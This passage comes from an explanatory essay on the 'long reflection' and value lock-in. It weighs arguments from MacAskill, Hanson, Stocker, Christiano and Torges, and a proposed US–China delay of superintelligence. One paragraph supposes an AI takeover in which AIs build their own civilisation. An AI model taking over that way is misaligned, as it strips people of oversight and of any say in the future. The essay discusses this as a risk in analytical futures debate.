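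Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book of that name, goes further and ranks the American founding among the biggest successes of people trying to shape the distant future. But this example was chosen in hindsight, and failed attempts are easy to overlook, such as the French constitution of 1791, which lasted about a year. The American case shows that the influence of a lucky start can grow for a long time, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted which start would be lucky.

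### Do the effects wash out?

Most attempts to fix a society's values have failed. MacAskill lists many of them to show how often powerful people try. Mary I burned Protestants to make England Catholic, and within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. Pol Pot abolished religion in Cambodia and fell from power before the decade ended. The Albigensian Crusade, which killed about 200,000 people, did help to destroy Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. But the Reformation broke the Catholic Church's hold on western Europe less than two centuries after the last Cathars disappeared.

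Many people conclude that the effects of whatever we do now will eventually fade, unless it prevents extinction. Suppose a reformer raises the chance that society will hold some good value from 50% to 60%. If there is a 1% chance each year of an upheaval that reshuffles society's values at random, her 10-point gain will shrink to less than 4 points after a century and less than 0.0005 points after a millennium.

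MacAskill replies that centuries of upheaval do not show that upheaval will continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot. Death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions caused most past upheaval, and technology may remove these causes.

The reply works only if upheavals become rarer fast enough. If the reformer's 1% annual chance of upheaval falls by 2% of itself every year, the expected number of future upheavals is only

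0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5,

and about 6 of her 10 points will last forever. If the chance falls quickly at first but then stays at 0.01% a year, nearly two thirds of whatever gain was left will disappear in the following 10,000 years. A roulette wheel stops because friction slows it and nobody pushes it again. A civilisation may go on being pushed, and some of the technologies on MacAskill's list could do the pushing. People who can rewrite their own minds might use that power to change constantly.

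Still, the failure of past tyrannies is weaker evidence than it looks, because every one of those tyrants was mortal and depended on soldiers who might desert. Anyone who bases an objection on those failures has to explain why a ruler without these weaknesses would fail too.

MacAskill also questions whether extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, preventing extinction would determine whether any civilisation existed only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise it would affect which one did. AI takeover is an even clearer example of an event that changes who is there, since the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own.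 Anyone who thinks a takeover would make the distant future worse already believes that events this century can predictably affect its quality.

### Early plasticity, later rigidity

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot and then sets. Schliesser (2022), reviewing the book on the blog Crooked Timber in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, finds little evidence that societies follow this pattern. MacAskill gives no measure of how malleable a society is, and he describes the present both as unusually open and as dominated by a single global culture. His main example of an open period is the philosophically diverse Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, which Schliesser points out is also called the Warring States period. Schliesser thinks the absence of an empire helped keep values diverse, and that anyone worried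 about rigidity should therefore study which institutions prevent empires.

He also denies that technology naturally makes values more alike. Writing let ideas last for thousands of years, but it also let people express far more of them. AI could have the same effect, although the feedback between chatbots and their users described earlier might counteract this.

Schliesser's sharpest criticism is that *AGI and Lock-in* in effect assumes world peace, because one of its premises is that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the permanent institution and give it the means to defend itself. The 2025 essay partly answers him by describing ways to lock things in without agreement. In an intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI so quickly that a country with a small lead could soon overpower everyone else. Several rivals could also each entrench themselves behind strong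 defences. But the first route, though it doesn't require an unlikely peace, depends on a conquest that might not succeed, and the second leaves many different values in power.

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) separates two processes that he thinks MacAskill confuses in his book. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition continues until the fittest values are the most common. Immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Immortals can compete with one another, as bacteria do. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely but often change their values, and software "rots" although it never dies.

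The comparison with software is not quite fair to MacAskill. Programs usually stop working because the systems around them change or because people keep editing them, but an unedited file can stay the same for as long as someone repairs the copies. A ruler would find it harder to keep a changing world under the control of an old file. Hanson's point about competition is stronger. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, asks why natural selection would not continue among immortal institutions with conflicting values. It probably would, unless defence were so easy that the losers survived. But continued selection would also be bad for a long reflection, because it would favour whatever helps values to spread.

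Hanson also expects any empire from Earth to meet alien rivals in about a billion years, so "forever" overstates how long a regime could last. This hardly affects the sixth premise, because a billion-year regime would still last 100,000 times as long as a 10,000-year reflection.

Nobody has shown in detail how the whole process of lock-in would work. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history. He calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

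### How soon it could happen

Most of the mechanisms that could fix the future before reflection ends depend on AGI. In August 2025, MacAskill cited Metaculus forecasts that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He estimated a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years.

Forecasts have since moved much closer. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs. Previously, even the most bullish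 of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against plans that work only if everything happens that year. Such forecasts can change fast. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, found that AI was advancing at only 70–90% of the speed in that scenario. But forecasters have usually expected too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, and only a little.

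For a superhuman AI researcher to lock anything in, someone would still have to turn the resulting technology into lasting power, and governments could decide to slow down. *AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ten years is a long time in AI policy, but only 1% of a thousand-year reflection. If these forecasts are even roughly right, the tools for fixing the future will arrive long before anyone has finished reflecting, and probably before humanity has reached existential security.

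MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal chances. The variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the chance of an excellent future to either 79% or 21%. That would be a large change, but most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

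The figure of a third is MacAskill's personal judgement, not the result of a model, and he stresses that he is not confident the events will occur. Someone who shared Hanson's doubts could reasonably choose a much smaller number. Even a tenth would correspond to a shift from 50% to either 66% or 34%, far more than any previous century has plausibly decided.

### Who still has the choice

An early lock-in might not be a complete disaster. In the example of the crowded and sparse plans, choosing immediately was worth 60 and a safe wait was worth 80. Suppose somebody might seize control during the wait and pick one of the two plans at random, which would be worth 50 on average. Waiting would still be better if the chance of this was below two thirds. But if the person who seized control would build only monuments to himself, which were worth nothing, waiting would be better only if the chance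 was below 25%.

The danger also gives careful people a reason to act early. MacAskill points out that leaving the future open can look morally reckless to anyone who fears what others would do with it. A liberal might want to entrench her values in case fascists take over later, and a fascist has the same reason to entrench his. Suppose each of two groups values seizing control now at 60 and reflecting together at 80, but gets nothing if it waits while the other seizes control. Each should wait only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. Both could prefer to reflect and still seize control because neither trusted the other enough.

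A civilisation that waits 10,000 years would lose a negligible share of the galaxies to cosmic expansion, but a rival could launch probes towards all the rest within a few decades, despite the size of the universe. The patient civilisation will benefit from what it learns only if it can still decide the future once reflection ends. To keep that ability, it would need enough power to stop anyone else from deciding first, and a central authority with that much power could lock in its own values.

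## Whether irreversible choices can be postponed without freezing society

The seventh premise is that people can put off irreversible steps for as long as the reflection lasts, carry on with the rest of life, and then stop reflecting and act. Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that they can't, because pausing would require controlling far more than a few spaceships.

Hanson starts with people's everyday choices, which tend to move together because each one changes what others expect and want. A family that buys a car leaves the local railway with fewer passengers. If 2% of the remaining passengers switch to cars each year, almost two thirds will have switched after 50 years. By then the railway may have closed, and the town may have spread into suburbs that nobody can reach without a car. Nobody chose this outcome, but undoing it would be very expensive. Hanson thinks changes this broad and deep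 are common and take only a few decades.

A society that postponed every irreversible change for centuries would therefore have to restrain ordinary choices too. Governments can watch a limited number of weapons and factories to prevent a nuclear war, but to stop gradual change they would have to watch how people everywhere travel, work and marry. Hanson says coordination on this scale would deserve to be called "world government".

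People living through a long pause for reflection would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the pause might last forever. Hanson would rather have unregulated competition between emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers, than a long reflection that never ended.

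A static world might be less unnatural than this suggests. For most of history, people lived much as their grandparents had, and many people today support movements to slow or reverse change. But if people adapt easily to a static world, Hanson has even more reason to fear that they would never leave it.

### How little could a pause forbid?

Ord doesn't want a single world government, which he warns could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity could become safe with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", just enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

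This only partly answers Hanson, because Ord is describing the rules needed to prevent catastrophes, and a pause on irreversible choices might need many more. But Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so the difficulty of a pause depends a lot on what it would forbid, as four cases show.

| Choice | How hard it is to undo | What a ban would have to control | What happens if a few people break it |
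|---|---|---|---|
| Launching probes to other galaxies | Almost impossible | Rockets and large power plants in space | A few probes could claim many galaxies |
| Redesigning human biology | Hard once most people have changed | Clinics and laboratories everywhere | Most people stay as they were |
| Granting AI systems votes | Hard once they can outvote humans | Governments | One country changes its politics |
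| Ordinary cultural change | Often very hard after a few decades | Nearly everything people do | Very little |

A ban on probes would be fairly easy to enforce while all rockets leave from Earth. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that interceptors able to attempt to shoot down every rocket launched from today's fixed sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States is already developing a missile defence system with similar abilities. According to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), the country could also have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors or attacking American launch sites. The country enforcing the ban would also be free to launch its own rockets.

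The ban would become harder to enforce as industry spread into space. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed takes at least 150 billion kilowatt-hours, or about $8 billion of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. But 1,000 square kilometres of 30%-efficient solar panels in space could generate that much energy in 16 days. Governments would have to limit such power plants or inspect them all.

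A ban on redesigning human biology would require more intrusive inspection. Every fertility clinic would have to obey it, and parents could travel to a country that didn't enforce it. Officials would also have to distinguish redesign from medicine, though the boundary is blurred. But the ban could still serve its purpose if it sometimes failed. If it stopped 99% of 1,000 attempts, ten edited children would be born, and everyone else could still decide what humanity should become. By contrast, if ten self-replicating probes escaped, each could settle a galaxy and send out more probes from there.

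Only governments can grant votes, and they have to do it in public, so a ban on votes for AI systems would need a treaty but very little surveillance. A country that broke the ban could later repeal its law, but perhaps only for a short time. If it gave votes to a million AI systems and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber 8 billion people after 13 years. Delay could also seriously wrong AI systems that deserved a vote, because they would have no say in the meantime. Instead of a full ban, a country might give AI systems 5% of the seats in parliament for 20 years. They could not outvote everyone else, though they might decide the result when the human parties were evenly split.

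Nobody could ban lasting cultural change without policing what people say to one another, and such a ban would make the reflection pointless. Hanson's argument therefore succeeds against a pause on everything irreversible, but a pause only on launching probes could leave almost all of ordinary life unaffected. However, this narrower pause would protect the galaxies without protecting the values of the people who will eventually decide what to do with them.

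### Who would break it?

People would also have to obey the pause. Stocker points out that many of them would have to give up gains within their reach for the sake of people they would never meet. If the reflection lasted 10,000 years, about 500 generations would face this demand. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether living people should be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a floor, so that others can one day dance on it.

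Most people would have to give up much less under a narrow pause. They could still get rich and cure diseases, and few of them would mind going without a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach. But anyone who wanted as many galaxies as possible would have to give up a lot, and those people are the most likely to break the pause.

Stocker argues that selfish groups will break the pause if being first to explore the galaxy is valuable enough. Once everyone knows this, nobody will expect the reflection to finish, so they will have even less reason to wait. The problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. In the previous section's example, seizing control was worth 60 and reflecting together was worth 80, so each of the two groups had to be 75% sure that the other would wait. With ten groups acting independently, each would have to be about 97% sure of every other group, and with 100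 groups, about 99.7%.

Stocker's conclusion that the chance of finishing would be zero follows only if nobody can stop a group that breaks the pause. Suppose there are two groups, a system stops half of all attempts to launch, and a group that tries and fails gets nothing. Trying is worth 30, while waiting is worth at least 40 even if the other group is certain to try, so both should wait. With ten groups, the system would have to stop about 81% of attempts to have the same effect. Imperfect enforcement can therefore work, but it has to be much better when many groups can launch.

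Stocker expects enforcement to require authoritarian institutions, which are among the things people were supposed to reflect on first. He sees the same problem in reaching safety, since ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill also imagined that people might enhance their intelligence before they began to reflect, but whether to enhance humans is one of the questions they would reflect on.

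This objection is strongest against permanent arrangements. A treaty that lets each country inspect the others' launch sites is much easier to undo than a world government. But if no such treaty could keep humanity safe, Stocker would be right that some of the largest choices have to be made before the reflection.

### Fixing some rules to keep the rest open

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls a version of this problem the "lock-in paradox". A society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. If it leaves everything open, including who may seize power, someone may seize it and remove the other options.

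A society could try to lock in as little as possible. It would need to forbid anyone from taking over or doing the few things covered by the pause. It would also need to protect free speech, because people can't correct mistakes they aren't allowed to discuss, and to have a procedure for changing all of these rules. MacAskill told Wiblin that the US Constitutional Convention did something similar by locking in a process of deliberation that allowed for experiments.

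The American example also shows how fixed rules can go wrong. The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and nobody could amend that clause until then. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, as soon as the clause expired, though slavery itself lasted until 1865. The clause was unjust, but its expiry date limited the damage. Another clause, which prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, has no expiry date.

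Forethought faces the same difficulty in its proposal to send an AI police officer with every spacecraft. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress everywhere, but dangerous people would find a loophole in rules that were too narrow, or rewrite ones that were too easy to change. The officers would accept rule changes from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote to ban something new. But as space expanded, these changes would eventually stop reaching distant settlements.

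The officers might also need to watch every large industrial site around each star. They could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies and a disaster in one could no longer spread to others. But then nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering. Forethought would probably oppose the whole plan without strong guarantees that the officers would enforce only the agreed rules.

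### How to end a pause

Stocker asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on philosophy together would ever want to stop. Even if most of them did want to stop, the voting rule could keep the pause going. Suppose 200 countries must all agree to end it, and each is 99% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is only 13%. If a two-thirds majority were enough, they would almost certainly end the pause.

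An expiry date puts the burden on people who want to extend the pause. Suppose a pause lasts 50 years and then ends unless two thirds of countries vote to renew it. If each vote has a 95% chance of success, the pause will last about 1,000 years on average, but its chance of reaching 10,000 years is only about 1 in 27,000. Hanson's small group could no longer prolong the pause forever, but just over a third of countries could end it before anyone had found the answer.

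People could also agree to stop reflecting once arguments no longer changed anyone's mind, since further reflection would probably not be useful. But fashion and propaganda also change minds, so opinions might never settle. They could also settle too early if everyone had become dogmatic.

People could prevent endless disagreement by agreeing, before the pause began, on how to divide the galaxies if they had not reached a consensus by a fixed date. However, a group promised 10% under this fallback would have little reason to accept a deal that gave it 5%, even if the deal was better for everyone else, and might wait for the deadline instead.

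### Viatopia

Viatopia, MacAskill's looser target, does not depend on a formal pause. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents it as a waystation at which society is already heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. *Why viatopia is important* quotes an earlier definition, which described a society that "can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". The newer definition is more demanding, because a society that can guide itself well might still fail to do so.

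MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative to two approaches. Utopians decide what a perfect society would be and aim for it, but past utopias often look terrible to later generations. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time. He has more sympathy for this approach, but he thinks superintelligence will create too many huge problems at once for people to manage without some idea of where they are going. He compares humanity to lost travellers who may not know where they should end up but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

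The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to coordinate to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

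A society also has to steer towards good futures and away from terrible ones. To do this, MacAskill suggests, it should keep many different futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and organise debates so that better arguments win over time. Its decisions should help people achieve what they value as fully as possible, and all these arrangements should be hard to overturn.

MacAskill says the list is provisional. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but a society could meet these conditions without setting aside a period for philosophy. That avoids Hanson's frozen world but gives up the long reflection's clearest instruction, to wait before doing anything irreversible. The conditions can also conflict, and the list doesn't include weights. For example, MacAskill asks whether society should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer. The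 list alone doesn't settle this, because abundance is a reason to go faster and low risk is a reason to go slower. The last condition also brings back the lock-in paradox, since arrangements that nobody can easily overturn are hard to correct.

After publishing the essay, MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk want to concentrate power in very few hands, perhaps even a single actor's, to get through the dangerous period. He disagrees, because any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would keep them even after reflecting.

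If superintelligence has to come from a single project, MacAskill would therefore prefer a coalition of democracies to one country. If each democracy has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, and these risks are independent, the chance that all five members of a coalition do so is about 0.03%. A shared crisis could make that chance much higher. Spreading power would also make a pause harder to maintain, because more groups could break it. MacAskill admits a "huge tension" between opposing concentrated power and planning an international project that would have a great deal of it.

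### Compete now, decide later

Paul Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* explores how people might deliberate without anyone having to stop competing. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, including by learning from one another and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning for office and fighting wars. It rewards people for becoming good at winning, which may not be how they would choose to change.

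If Alice and Bob agreed to pause their competition while they thought, they would have to stop both fighting and any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thinks this is a lot to ask. He suggests that they let AIs make money for them and protect them, while Alice and Bob live and think at their own pace. When they know what they want, they can tell their AIs how to use the resources. This works only if the AIs do what their owners want.

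Christiano's plan could leave open what to do with the galaxies, but not who gets them. If Alice's AIs launch first, she may own nearly everything by the time she and Bob have finished thinking. Their competition could also waste resources or cause wars.

Alice and Bob could insure themselves against losing by making a deal before they know who will win. Suppose each has an even chance of winning all 100 units of resources, and each values resources at the square root of their amount. The gamble is worth 5 to each, while an equal split is worth about 7.1. Once Alice has won, she has no selfish reason to share. But negotiating a detailed agreement takes time, and the competition may end before they finish. Christiano considers some strange solutions, such as Alice and Bob agreeing not to find out who has won until they have made a better deal.

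He is more worried about persuasion, which is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice can learn from Bob's arguments, but Bob can also use them to manipulate her. If they think separately to avoid this, they can't correct each other's mistakes.

Competition also normally reduces the influence of communities with bad habits of reasoning. Under Christiano's plan, such a community could keep its resources and spend them on something absurd. In a discussion of the essay, he distinguishes the hopeful view that only a few groups would go wrong from the gloomy view that nearly all would. He sees little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread, but he would still like to keep safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

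### Could a short pause be enough?

A pause of a few months would be much easier to maintain than one of 10,000 years. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, notes a shift from MacAskill's 2018 figures to a description of viatopia in which reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time", because superintelligence could do so much thinking in a short period. Torges's impression is that people in the field now take seriously a reflection lasting only weeks or months.

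Torges thinks this confuses learning with what he calls becoming. AI can help people learn facts very quickly, or they can defer to it. But becoming means changing what one values, and being told the result doesn't produce the change. Suppose an AI tells a man that he would give up his desire for revenge if he became a more whole person. He may believe it and still want revenge. He could let an AI decide for him, but he would have to choose whether it should follow his present values or the values he might have later.

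Torges therefore expects this kind of reflection to take place on the timescale of a human life. AI could still help, much as a mentor or a friend does. If he is right, a pause might have to last decades, far longer than a few months but far shorter than 10,000 years. Digital people might live through decades of experience in a few days, but creating them is one of the choices a careful society might want to postpone.

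### The most ambitious current plan lasts ten years

Even a ten-year delay is ambitious by the standards of current proposals. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, explained it in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The plan would slow AI research, make it almost completely transparent and spread the technology widely. It would also make progress reversible by destroying newly built data centres if the deal collapsed, so that nobody could use them to race even faster than before.

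The plan resembles Ord's minimum of binding rules. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it kept the agreement. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Enforcement would become harder if researchers learned to train powerful AIs with fewer chips. If the required number halved every year, a project that needed a million chips at the start of the delay would need only about 1,000 ten years later. Governments might also want more control than the plan gives them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government that really believed superintelligence was coming would take over the AI companies.

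Society would still change radically. In the scenario, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo expects new ideologies to replace the old political factions. Hanson thinks nobody could reverse broad changes of this kind, and the plan includes no measures to stop them.

Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of governments adopting something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He told Axios' *First look* that recommending what would be good is still worthwhile, even if the audience probably won't listen.

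The plan would also allow the pause to continue indefinitely after 2040 if researchers had not yet learned how to make superintelligence safe. But an agreement with a 90% chance of surviving each decade would have only a 43% chance of lasting 80 years, and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years.
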